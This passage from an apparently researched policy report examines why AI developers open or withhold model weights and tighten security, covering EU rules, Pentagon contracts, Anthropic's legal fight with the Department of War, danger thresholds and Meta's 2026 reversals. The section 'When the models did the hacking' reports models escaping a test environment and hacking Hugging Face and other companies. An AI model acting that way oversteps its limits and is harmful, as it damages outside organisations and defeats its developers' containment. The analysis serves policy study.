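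The Act limits the incentive further. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk", and such a model loses the exemption even if the developer gives it away. Most of the relevant flagship models probably exceed that figure. The incentive also depends on how regulators define openness. If they required developers to publish their training data, none of the sixteen notable releases that Mozilla examined would qualify.

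European law can also make developers less open. Meta's licence for Llama 4 excluded companies based in the EU, although people elsewhere could download and use the model. Meta may have had several reasons, but the AI Act's exemption for open models does not seem to have attracted it. Mistral, the European developer most likely to value the exemption, released its first open model before the Act became law.

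### What defence customers ask for

Governments also influence developers by buying from them. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to help the military adopt advanced AI (CDAO, 2025).

Meta, by contrast, released Llama's weights publicly before it allowed military use. Its rules prohibited such use, but in November 2024 it made an exception for US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors. The exception gave these users permission to use weights they could already obtain.

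Classified work requires a company to prove that it can protect secrets. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a case that Anthropic brought against the government, describes how the military's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The clearance allows Anthropic to support classified projects. In June 2025 the government also authorised Claude for FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest levels of cloud certification for information that is sensitive but not classified.

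Such requirements give developers a reason to spend money on security, which revenue from ordinary customers may not do. But they mainly protect the government's information, so a company could meet them in the systems it uses for defence work and still guard its weights poorly elsewhere.

The developer's control also depends on how the military receives the model. Anthropic supplies special versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, to the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) or to one of its contractors. Once the model is on the Department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It cannot update the model like ordinary software, and must train a new one to replace it. A monitoring system scores how risky each prompt looks, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and its usage policy is only a contract term.

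The military gets several of the advantages of an open-weights model, including independence from the developer, while everyone else can use the model only through access that the developer controls. That helps explain why military customers have given developers little reason to publish their weights. Each such arrangement also puts a copy of the model outside the developer's control, so the security of the weights depends partly on the customer and its contractors.

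### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's refusal of some military uses is evidence of its founders' beliefs, and it is also the clearest test of what a government customer can demand. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude during talks about using it on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to include an "any lawful use" condition in every contract for AI services.

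Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War* (2026) quotes him as saying that current systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted partly autonomous weapons and foreign intelligence work, but considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. More than 300 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting him.

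On 27 February, about an hour after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In early March the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misused one of the laws. She found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage a model already on military systems. She found the government's conduct inconsistent because officials had considered calling the company essential to national security a few days before they called it a threat.

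Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that a model with too many restrictions would fail during an operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as continuing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed several rulings that favoured presidents since 2018.

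The dispute is evidence against the simple claim that government contracts decide a company's policies, because Anthropic gave up defence work to keep two restrictions. But it also shows that government customers can change a company's rules, since Anthropic had accepted most of what the Department wanted. By January 2026 its policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations, which its commercial policy did not. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. However, these changes concern what customers may do with a model, not who may have its weights.

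The government's threat was also far larger than its contract. Anthropic's award was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, which was about 1% of its annualized revenue of roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025. But Anthropic estimated that the designations and the ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, because many of its other customers also work for the military. The Department was using a power to exclude companies from the market, which goes beyond an ordinary customer's right to buy from someone else. The episode therefore supports the pressure claim more than the contract claim, though even this pressure did not change Anthropic's answer.

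### Four similar awards, four postures

The July 2025 awards allow a fairer test of whether contracts affect openness, because four developers received the same kind of contract with the same ceiling at the same time.

| Developer | Open-weights language models before the award | Open-weights language models after the award |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | None |
| Google | Gemma | Further Gemma models |
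| OpenAI | GPT-2 (2019) | gpt-oss (August 2025) |
| xAI | Grok-1 (2024) | Grok 2.5 (August 2025) |

The four companies did not become more alike in openness after receiving defence contracts. Anthropic continued to publish no model weights, Google continued to publish the weights of small models, and OpenAI and xAI each published the weights of a model the following month. Since all four had contracts, the contracts cannot explain these differences.

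There are two reasons for caution. A ceiling is the most that the government may spend, so the companies may have earned very different amounts. All four also kept their best models private, so defence work could still explain that shared choice. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had private flagships long before July 2025, and xAI had kept its flagships private since Grok-1.5. Mistral kept some of its flagships private without a Pentagon award. The awards were also small compared with the companies' other income. For OpenAI, the maximum of $100 million a year was about 0.2% of what it was earning by late 2026, which is probably too little to determine what it does with its most valuable product.

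### Contracts may follow posture

Government contracts are a more plausible explanation for security choices than for openness choices, because clearances and cloud certifications impose real requirements. The press reported OpenAI's new limits on staff in July 2025, the same month as the contract awards. Anthropic activated its higher security standard in May 2025, the month before Claude received its cloud authorisations.

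The usual reply is that the government chooses suppliers that already protect their systems well, so a link between defence work and good security may only show that officials are careful buyers. Anthropic's record partly supports this. It spent 18 months being vetted for its clearance, and it had its cloud authorisations before it won the award. Its founders' beliefs also gave them their own reasons to want strong security.

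But a company may tighten its security in the hope of winning contracts, in which case the money would also come after the posture. The order of events therefore doesn't show whether a company wants security for its own sake or is preparing to sell to the military. How it responds to losing the prospect of such work would be better evidence. If contracts were Anthropic's main reason for guarding its models, it should have spent less on security after February 2026. That test is hard to apply because a preliminary injunction kept the government from enforcing much of the ban for several months, and officials went on working with Anthropic even as they fought it in court. The National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

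The reply about careful buyers is weaker for openness. Officials do not seem to have chosen suppliers by how open they were, since the government bought from one company that publishes no weights and three that publish some, and encouraged its agencies to use Llama. It bought only from American companies, so nationality may affect which developers get defence work, and what security they must then provide, without affecting which of them publish their weights.

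## The view that incidents and perceived danger decide

The two security changes among the twelve, Anthropic's higher standard of May 2025 and OpenAI's limits on staff access that July, both happened close in time to defence contracts, but people involved gave other reasons. Anthropic cited tests of its newest model. People close to OpenAI, speaking to the Financial Times, cited alleged copying by a Chinese rival. Commentators often treat both reasons as "security concerns", but they support two claims that lead to different predictions.

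The incident claim is that developers tighten security after an incident has harmed them. Strong security slows researchers down every day, and a security team may struggle to justify it until it can point to a theft or a leak. If the claim is right, tightening should follow an incident the company knew about, and the new measures should close the gap the incident exposed.

The claim about perceived danger is that developers tighten controls in response to their own test results or fears, before any harm occurs. A company can't take back a stolen copy of its model's weights, so one that waits for a theft before tightening controls acts too late. If this view is right, we would expect companies to tighten controls around the time of a new model or a worrying test result, whether or not anyone has attacked them.

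### Two early breaches

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case. Within days someone had put the full model on a public file-sharing network. VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta asked websites to take copies down but told VICE it still thought its release strategy balanced "responsibility and openness".

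In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask whether Meta had changed its policies because of the leak, and whether it had considered giving researchers an API instead of the weights (U.S. Senate, 2023). The incident claim predicts that kind of tightening, but six weeks later Meta did the opposite and published Llama 2 for anyone to use, including most businesses. Its announcement did not mention the leak. It called openness "safer", because outsiders could find and fix faults, and reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model (Meta, 2023).

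Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in *Meta releases big, new open-source AI large language model*, thought that Meta had given up trying to contain LLaMA and embraced its release. That may explain why Meta stopped chasing copies of the old model, but not why it released Llama 2, which nobody had leaked. Meta more likely learned from the leak that developers wanted its models and that free copies did it little harm, since it was not selling access. If so, an incident can lead a company to tighten or loosen its controls, and supporters of the incident claim need to say in advance which kinds lead to tightening. Incidents that reduce sales are one obvious candidate, but then revenue would explain much of the decision.

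Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story, reports that executives told staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI. The executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

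Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed work at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, then sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024 over a separate leak. He called the dismissal politically motivated, while OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to it.

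The public learned of the breach in July 2024, about fifteen months after the staff did. By then OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee and appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. But OpenAI presented the committee as a way to handle the risks of future technology, and its head of security said the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. The breach may still have influenced these decisions, because OpenAI could hardly have cited it publicly while keeping it secret.

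### DeepSeek and the limits on OpenAI's staff

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model, and OpenAI accused it of distillation. Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* that David Sacks made the same accusation. DeepSeek did not comment when the Financial Times later raised the claim.

That July the newspaper reported that OpenAI had made its security much stricter. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarised the report, the company had adopted a system called "tenting", in which employees learn about a project only if they have been admitted to it. It also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, kept some systems off outside networks and vetted staff more carefully. One person said of the early months, "you either had everything or nothing". Teams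 found it harder to work together, and some work slowed.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, another summary of the report, adds that OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and that DeepSeek's release sped up the effort. A person close to the security team said the episode had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". But City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI denied responding to any specific breach.

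Most of these measures do not address the alleged offence. Distillation requires only a model's answers, so a fingerprint scanner does nothing to prevent it. OpenAI did add safeguards against distillation, but tenting and staff vetting are defences against spies and disloyal employees. OpenAI had also already used tenting when it developed o1 in 2024, before R1 came out. DeepSeek probably sped up an existing plan, and may have made it easier to persuade staff to accept it.

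In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recalled that its models were approaching its "High" danger threshold for biology in June 2025, and that it planned additional security controls in response. This account supports the view that perceived danger shaped its security. It is compatible with the newspaper's sources, since OpenAI could have worried about both rivals and biological weapons, but it means that DeepSeek is not the only plausible cause. OpenAI also has a reason to prefer an account in which it was careful over one in which a rival caught it unprepared.

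### How a danger threshold works

Developers use danger thresholds to turn general fears into rules. They first describe a threat, then define how capable a model would have to be to make that threat seriously worse. The most common threats in the policies METR compared are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that greatly speeds up AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.

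The developer tests each important new model against the definition. It may give the model tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, ask specialists to try to get harmful help from it, or compare how well novices do with and without it. Anthropic's rule requires stronger protection if the model crosses the threshold or if the company cannot show that the model is far enough below it. The second condition matters because the tests are uncertain and a capable model can take a long time to assess.

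Developers use filters and refusals to keep customers from getting dangerous help, and security to keep anyone from stealing the weights and running the model without the filters. A test of whether a model gives dangerous help with viruses can therefore lead a developer to limit which employees can access the weights. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for models that reach its more severe "Critical" thresholds, even if the company never plans to release them.

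Thresholds also affect openness. Once a Claude model reaches the relevant threshold, Anthropic's policy requires testers to show that attackers are very unlikely to get dangerous help from it consistently. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that this test might be "difficult or impossible" to pass if it published the model's weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards. The policy therefore comes close to ruling out open weights for models above the threshold, but it gives Anthropic no such reason to keep models below it private.

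### Anthropic's higher standard

Anthropic's May 2025 decision is the best-documented case for the danger claim. Its threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, fell well short of the threshold but had improved on some related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to have stronger protections ready for its next top model, even if it had not yet established that they were needed.

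That model was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that it did much better than its predecessor on tasks involving acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could not rule that out, so it launched the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Neither the report nor Anthropic's shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, gives a theft as a reason.

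The standard introduced more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Anthropic also began to limit how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, copying them under this limit would take a long time, which gives defenders a chance to notice a theft.

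ASL-3 covers criminals, corporate spies, activist hackers, terrorists and the less targeted state programmes. It does not cover states that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with similar resources. It covers insider threats only from staff who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It does not cover staff who have such access or can request it for a limited time, though they are best placed to copy the weights.

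Eight days before the standard took effect, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude attacks by hostile states and by its own most trusted staff, in a revision dated 14 May 2025 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Anthropic's argument for excluding hostile states was that it expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to what they could already do. The argument is weaker for employees, because someone who took the weights could pass them to the amateurs the threshold is about. A more likely reason for excluding employees is that Anthropic could not yet guard against its most trusted staff without disrupting their work. Perceived danger seems to have determined when Anthropic tightened its security, and practical limits helped to determine by how much.

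A remark from the previous year makes the timing more convincing. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said "No, probably not" when discussing whether its latest technology could be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned it, according to The Star. Eleven months later the company had the same founders and the same main business but a more capable model, and it put ASL-3 into force. Her answer also counts against danger as an explanation of Anthropic's openness posture, because the company kept its weights private in 2024, when its president thought that sharing them would probably not do great harm.

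Test results do not explain why companies respond differently to similar dangers. By August 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said their strongest models might have dangerous abilities in biology. Google DeepMind said it had put RAND's level 2 in place, whereas Anthropic claimed to be protected against organised crime groups, which RAND places at level 3. Moonshot later responded to danger by removing cyberattack material from a model's training before publishing the weights. A company's beliefs, resources and business affect where it sets a threshold and what it does when a model reaches it.

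### Lapses that did not involve the weights

Anthropic had several security lapses after it adopted the higher standard. In March 2026 it accidentally made information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model public, and later that month it exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorized group reached the model through a contractor's access. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, attacksurfaceai considers these lapses together more worrying than the 2023 breach at OpenAI.

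Anthropic is not known to have lost its weights, which ASL-3 protects, in any of the three incidents. The incidents suggest that a company can guard its weights well and still be careless with other things. Outsiders cannot easily see what Anthropic changed internally afterwards, but that June it released Mythos 5 only to selected partners, the same kind of release that had gone wrong before.

### When the models did the hacking

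In the summer of 2026, developers faced a new kind of incident, in which their own models harmed other companies. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had compromised three companies during tests. Meta made a similar disclosure in early August, the third in two weeks according to Paganini's *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (2026).

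In Meta's case, Irregular, an outside testing firm, had accidentally given the model access to the internet. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that the incident involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the other company's internal systems. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), a senator welcomed Meta's openness about the incident but warned of the risk of using unreleased models internally with reduced safeguards.

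OpenAI made the largest changes. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls and strengthened the protection and encryption of the weights.

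OpenAI gave more details on 18 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety, and that some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold. The new controls would increase the computing needed for some kinds of training by an average of 20%. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must stop the run.

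OpenAI gave mixed explanations for these changes. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, as saying that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent a repeat. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes to both the hack and the finding about Astra.

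The measures suggest that both the hack and the test result influenced OpenAI. Isolated test environments and closer monitoring address the failure at Hugging Face. Encrypting weights would not have prevented that failure, but would make Astra harder to steal. OpenAI said that Astra had taken no part in the hack, so the pause on that model probably owes more to the test result. That result also led OpenAI to extend its monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools.

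On 10 August, days after disclosing the hack, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg argued the same day for distributing advanced AI broadly. This counts against the claim that incidents decide a developer's posture, though the mistake concerned how a contractor had tested a different model, so Meta could have corrected it without changing its release plans. Meta's fears about biological risk are more likely to have linked safety to openness, since it gave them as a reason for keeping Muse Spark closed in April.

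### The dates side by side

The table lists the incidents alongside three threshold findings. "Next move" is the next relevant change in posture, which the event may or may not have caused.

| Event | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incidents** | | | |
| LLaMA leaks | March 2023 | March 2023 | Meta publishes Llama 2, July 2023 |
| Hacker takes internal discussions at OpenAI | By April 2023 | July 2024 | OpenAI strengthens security from 2024 |
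| OpenAI alleges distillation by DeepSeek | By January 2025 | January 2025 | OpenAI tightens faster, by July 2025 |
| Anthropic exposes information and code | March 2026 | March 2026 | No visible change in how it releases models |
| OpenAI's models hack Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | OpenAI adds controls, August 2026 |
| Meta's model hacks a company | By early August 2026 | Early August 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Glimmer, 10 August 2026 |
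| **Threshold findings** | | | |
| Anthropic cannot rule out the weapons threshold | By May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 the same day |
| OpenAI nears its biology threshold | By June 2025 | June 2025 | OpenAI plans more security controls |
| OpenAI cannot rule out its Critical cyber threshold | 6 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI announces stricter controls the same day |

Developers tightened security soon after all three threshold findings. After the incidents, OpenAI tightened its posture three times, Meta loosened its releases twice, and Anthropic made no visible change. No incident led a developer to stop publishing weights, so incidents explain very little about openness.

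The short gaps between threshold findings and responses are weaker evidence for this view than they appear, because the company chooses when to announce both. It also writes the threshold and runs most of the tests. If a developer found something worrying and did nothing, outsiders would probably never hear of it, and the case would be missing from the table.

### Hidden incidents and slow upgrades

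A security upgrade made in response to a secret incident can look like foresight. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach secret, so if it had announced a major upgrade that summer, outsiders would have counted it as evidence for the danger claim. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's decision in 2025, since outsiders cannot be sure that it had suffered no theft.

Anthropic's earlier writing makes a hidden incident less likely to be the main cause. The company discussed the two-person rule for access to weights, one of the main ASL-3 controls, in a July 2023 post, almost two years before the standard took effect. It published the first version of its safety policy that September. Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls, and Anthropic decided to adopt the controls early after it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The idea for the two-person rule came from what Anthropic's leaders feared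 in 2023, so the case also supports the belief explanation.

Long lead times also make it hard to tell which security upgrades were responses to incidents. An upgrade that appears a few weeks after a breach has often been under way for months, and the real response may appear a year later. OpenAI's upgrade had likewise been under way for months before DeepSeek released R1. The dates when a company hired security staff, approved budgets and began building a control would be better evidence than the announcement date, but companies rarely publish them.

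Two incidents in October 2026 are too recent to judge. TechSpot reported that authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, accusing the engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. According to eSecurity Planet, researchers from the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software, reaching salary records and internal messages in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had exposed some customer contact details, but not weights, source code or conversations, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

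If either company tightens its rules on insiders or suppliers in 2027, supporters of the view that incidents decide will cite the events of October as the cause. Their case would be stronger if the company had no such plan before October. Anthropic's 2025 announcement had already promised better protection against the insiders that ASL-3 left out.

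## Meta's two reversals in 2026

Meta changed its openness posture twice in 2026 under the same founder and with the same main source of revenue. It had published its best models since 2023, then kept its best model private, and now publishes some models while selling access to the strongest.

### From Llama 2 to Muse Spark

Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and made it free for most commercial uses. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission and prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models. The user limit affected only a few of the largest technology companies. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, writes that the Llama models gave Meta influence over the AI industry while its rivals earned more by selling access. Meta gave up little for that influence, since Llama 2 was far weaker than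 the models its rivals sold.

Meta kept publishing its best models until Llama 4, which disappointed most reviewers in April 2025. Two months later, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in his letter *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also promised to share the benefits of AI as widely as possible, so he was already treating wide access to AI and the publication of weights as separate questions.

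The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. People could use it in Meta's AI app and on its website, and a few partners could try it through an API. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) described this as even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Muse Spark was good but not the best. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, it scored 89.5%, compared with 92.7% to 94.3% for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

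### Some models open, the best one closed

On 9 July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and gave outside developers access to it through an API. On 10 August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, alongside Zuckerberg's essay "The Future Is for Everyone". According to ICT Business' *Meta CEO says superintelligence is essential for global economy*, Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Meta made it by distilling Muse Spark 1.2. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use, including commercial use. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, within weeks.

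Meta took nine weeks to publish version 1.2, and by then it had better models. Version 1.3 came out on 2 September, and Wang called it "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced two versions of a new model and described them as the company's most capable. Meta kept their weights private, and three days later it published version 1.2 as Muse Spark Open.

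Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, emphasises that the release had limits. Meta says the licence's "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free, so others presumably have to pay or ask permission. The much smaller Glimmer has no such limits.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Meta and outside commentators have offered four main explanations for these decisions: danger, new products, Meta's rank among AI developers, and Zuckerberg's beliefs combined with US rivalry with China.

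| Explanation | April: Muse Spark | August: Glimmer released, Spark 1.2 promised | October: Wonder and Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Private, if the safeguards depend on Meta's control | Open only if the models are less dangerous or better protected | The same test for both models |
| New products | Private, if Meta plans to sell access | Open only if publication costs few sales | Wonder private, Spark possibly open |
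| Rank | Private, because it is ahead of free models | Weaker models open, the best one private | Wonder private, Spark open |
| Belief and rivalry with China | Open | Open | Both open |
| **What Meta did** | **Private** | **Opened Glimmer and promised its best public model** | **Wonder private, Spark open with limits** |

### What Meta's tests found

Meta said it withheld the weights in April for safety reasons, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026), and Wang said that early tests had pointed to biological risk. The company's own findings partly support him. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. Muse Spark had done substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge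 and laboratory troubleshooting.

The lower rating depended on Meta's control of the model. Meta had trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests and had built systems to detect persistent misuse and follow suspicious users over time. Neither safeguard would be reliable once the weights were public. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the safety policy in force that April, required the company to consider people who might retrain a model before it published any of that model's weights. The framework also barred the release of a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk. Meta therefore could not have published Muse Spark's weights in April without more work.

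But these findings do not show that Meta withheld the weights because of the danger. Its risk assessment already assumed a closed release, in which malicious users would not have the weights, so it did not test whether they could retrain the model. Meta also compared Muse Spark with open models on tasks that represent obstacles to making and using such weapons. One unnamed open model scored 56.3 on the biological tasks, against 50.0 for Muse Spark. The two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an attack, and Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3 on the chemical tasks. Someone looking for dangerous help could thus already download a model that was about as useful as Muse Spark for much of this work.

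Keeping Muse Spark private gave Meta a flagship model to guard. The company described an inventory of its weights, sensitivity scores that determine how strict the controls on each version are, and a team that watches for theft. It did not say which kinds of attacker these measures could stop, so it is unclear how well they protected the model.

By July the measured danger had increased. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta again rated the biological risk as high before safeguards, and it could no longer rule out a high risk of cyberattacks. The model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 65.4 to 92.9. A month later, Meta promised to open the next version. Five days earlier, according to a letter published by the U.S. Senate, it had disclosed that version 1.1 had hacked another organisation during a test. Measured danger alone would have given Meta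 more reason to keep its models closed in August than in April.

Better safeguards could still explain the change. Version 1.1 was far harder to trick into harmful answers than the original, and Muse Spark Open had extra safety training because Meta was publishing its weights. Meta said it met the thresholds for release and promised a full evaluation report. For an open model, however, it matters most whether the safeguards survive retraining. On the day of the model's release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for retraining it. Meta had also renamed its safety framework since April, and if it had also relaxed the requirements, the model could have passed without being any safer.

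Danger is therefore a plausible reason for the April closure and for some of the delay before October, but it does not explain why Meta wanted to return to open weights. Danger may matter more in future. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's independent board will now approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether the company follows them. The board's independence is limited, though, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect it.

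### New products to sell

In 2024, Zuckerberg partly justified open models by saying that Meta did not sell access to AI. That was changing by the time Muse Spark came out in April 2026. *Life After Llama*, a newsletter article on the release, interpreted the private API preview as a move to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Meta made the API more widely available in July. In October, it released Wonder through the API and its coding tool, Muse Code. *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Meta reserved the stronger version, Wonder Full, for Muse Code subscribers.

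In September, Meta also launched Muse, a personal agent that can work for hours on tasks such as planning and shopping. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that Muse has a large free allowance, with a paid subscription for heavier users. Zuckerberg hopes that Meta will eventually take a small share of the transactions the agent carries out. Business owners can connect Muse to Meta's advertising systems.

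These plans resolve the most obvious problem with the revenue explanation, which is that Meta remained an advertising company throughout. A developer that intends to sell access has a reason to withhold its best weights even before sales become large. The private preview in April is evidence that Meta already planned to sell access, although outsiders do not know how much money it expected to make.

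The reopening is harder to explain this way, because Meta was selling more AI products in October than in April. Publishing Spark 1.2 allowed hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI to sell access to the same model. Meta probably expected to lose few sales, because its paying customers could move to Wonder and the licence let Meta keep some control over commercial use of the older model. The personal agent also depends on Meta's apps and servers, so a company could not copy it with the weights of Spark 1.2 alone.

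New products therefore better explain which models Meta kept private than why it published any. The return to open weights may still have had a commercial purpose. Nolan suggests Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) presented the August announcement as a new attempt to fix a struggling strategy. Open models could attract developers who would otherwise have ignored Meta, but there is little evidence so far of how much that is worth to the company.

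### Meta's rank

By Habibi's measure, Meta had a good reason to keep Muse Spark private in April because it was ahead of the free models, which Llama 4 had not been.

The free alternatives then improved quickly, and within weeks of Kimi K3's release in July, Meta promised to publish Spark 1.2. When Meta released the model, it called it the most capable "US" open-weight model, which suggests that a Chinese one was better. Customers could already get similar or better models for free, so Meta had less to lose by releasing its own.

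The best evidence for the rank explanation comes from October, when Meta kept its strongest model private and published an older one three days later. This is the two-tier release that the rank explanation predicts. The timing also suggests that Meta may have waited nine weeks because it wanted a better model on sale before it gave away Spark 1.2. It may also have needed the time for safety training, and outsiders could not tell the two reasons apart from the delay alone.

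The August promise fits this explanation less well. Spark 1.2 was then the best model Meta offered to the public, so under a strict version of the theory it would have stayed private. But Meta knew what it was about to release. Version 1.3 followed in just over three weeks, and by early September Zuckerberg had told an interviewer that a much more advanced model would ship soon. A theory based on the rank Meta expected to hold can explain the promise, though outsiders can rarely measure expectations in advance.

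Zuckerberg's warning in the summer of 2025 that Meta might not open everything poses a similar problem. It came just three months after the Llama 4 failure, when the company was plainly behind and its rank favoured openness. The warning makes sense if he expected the new unit to catch up, and he was spending enough on it to make that believable, but it could also have reflected a real concern about danger.

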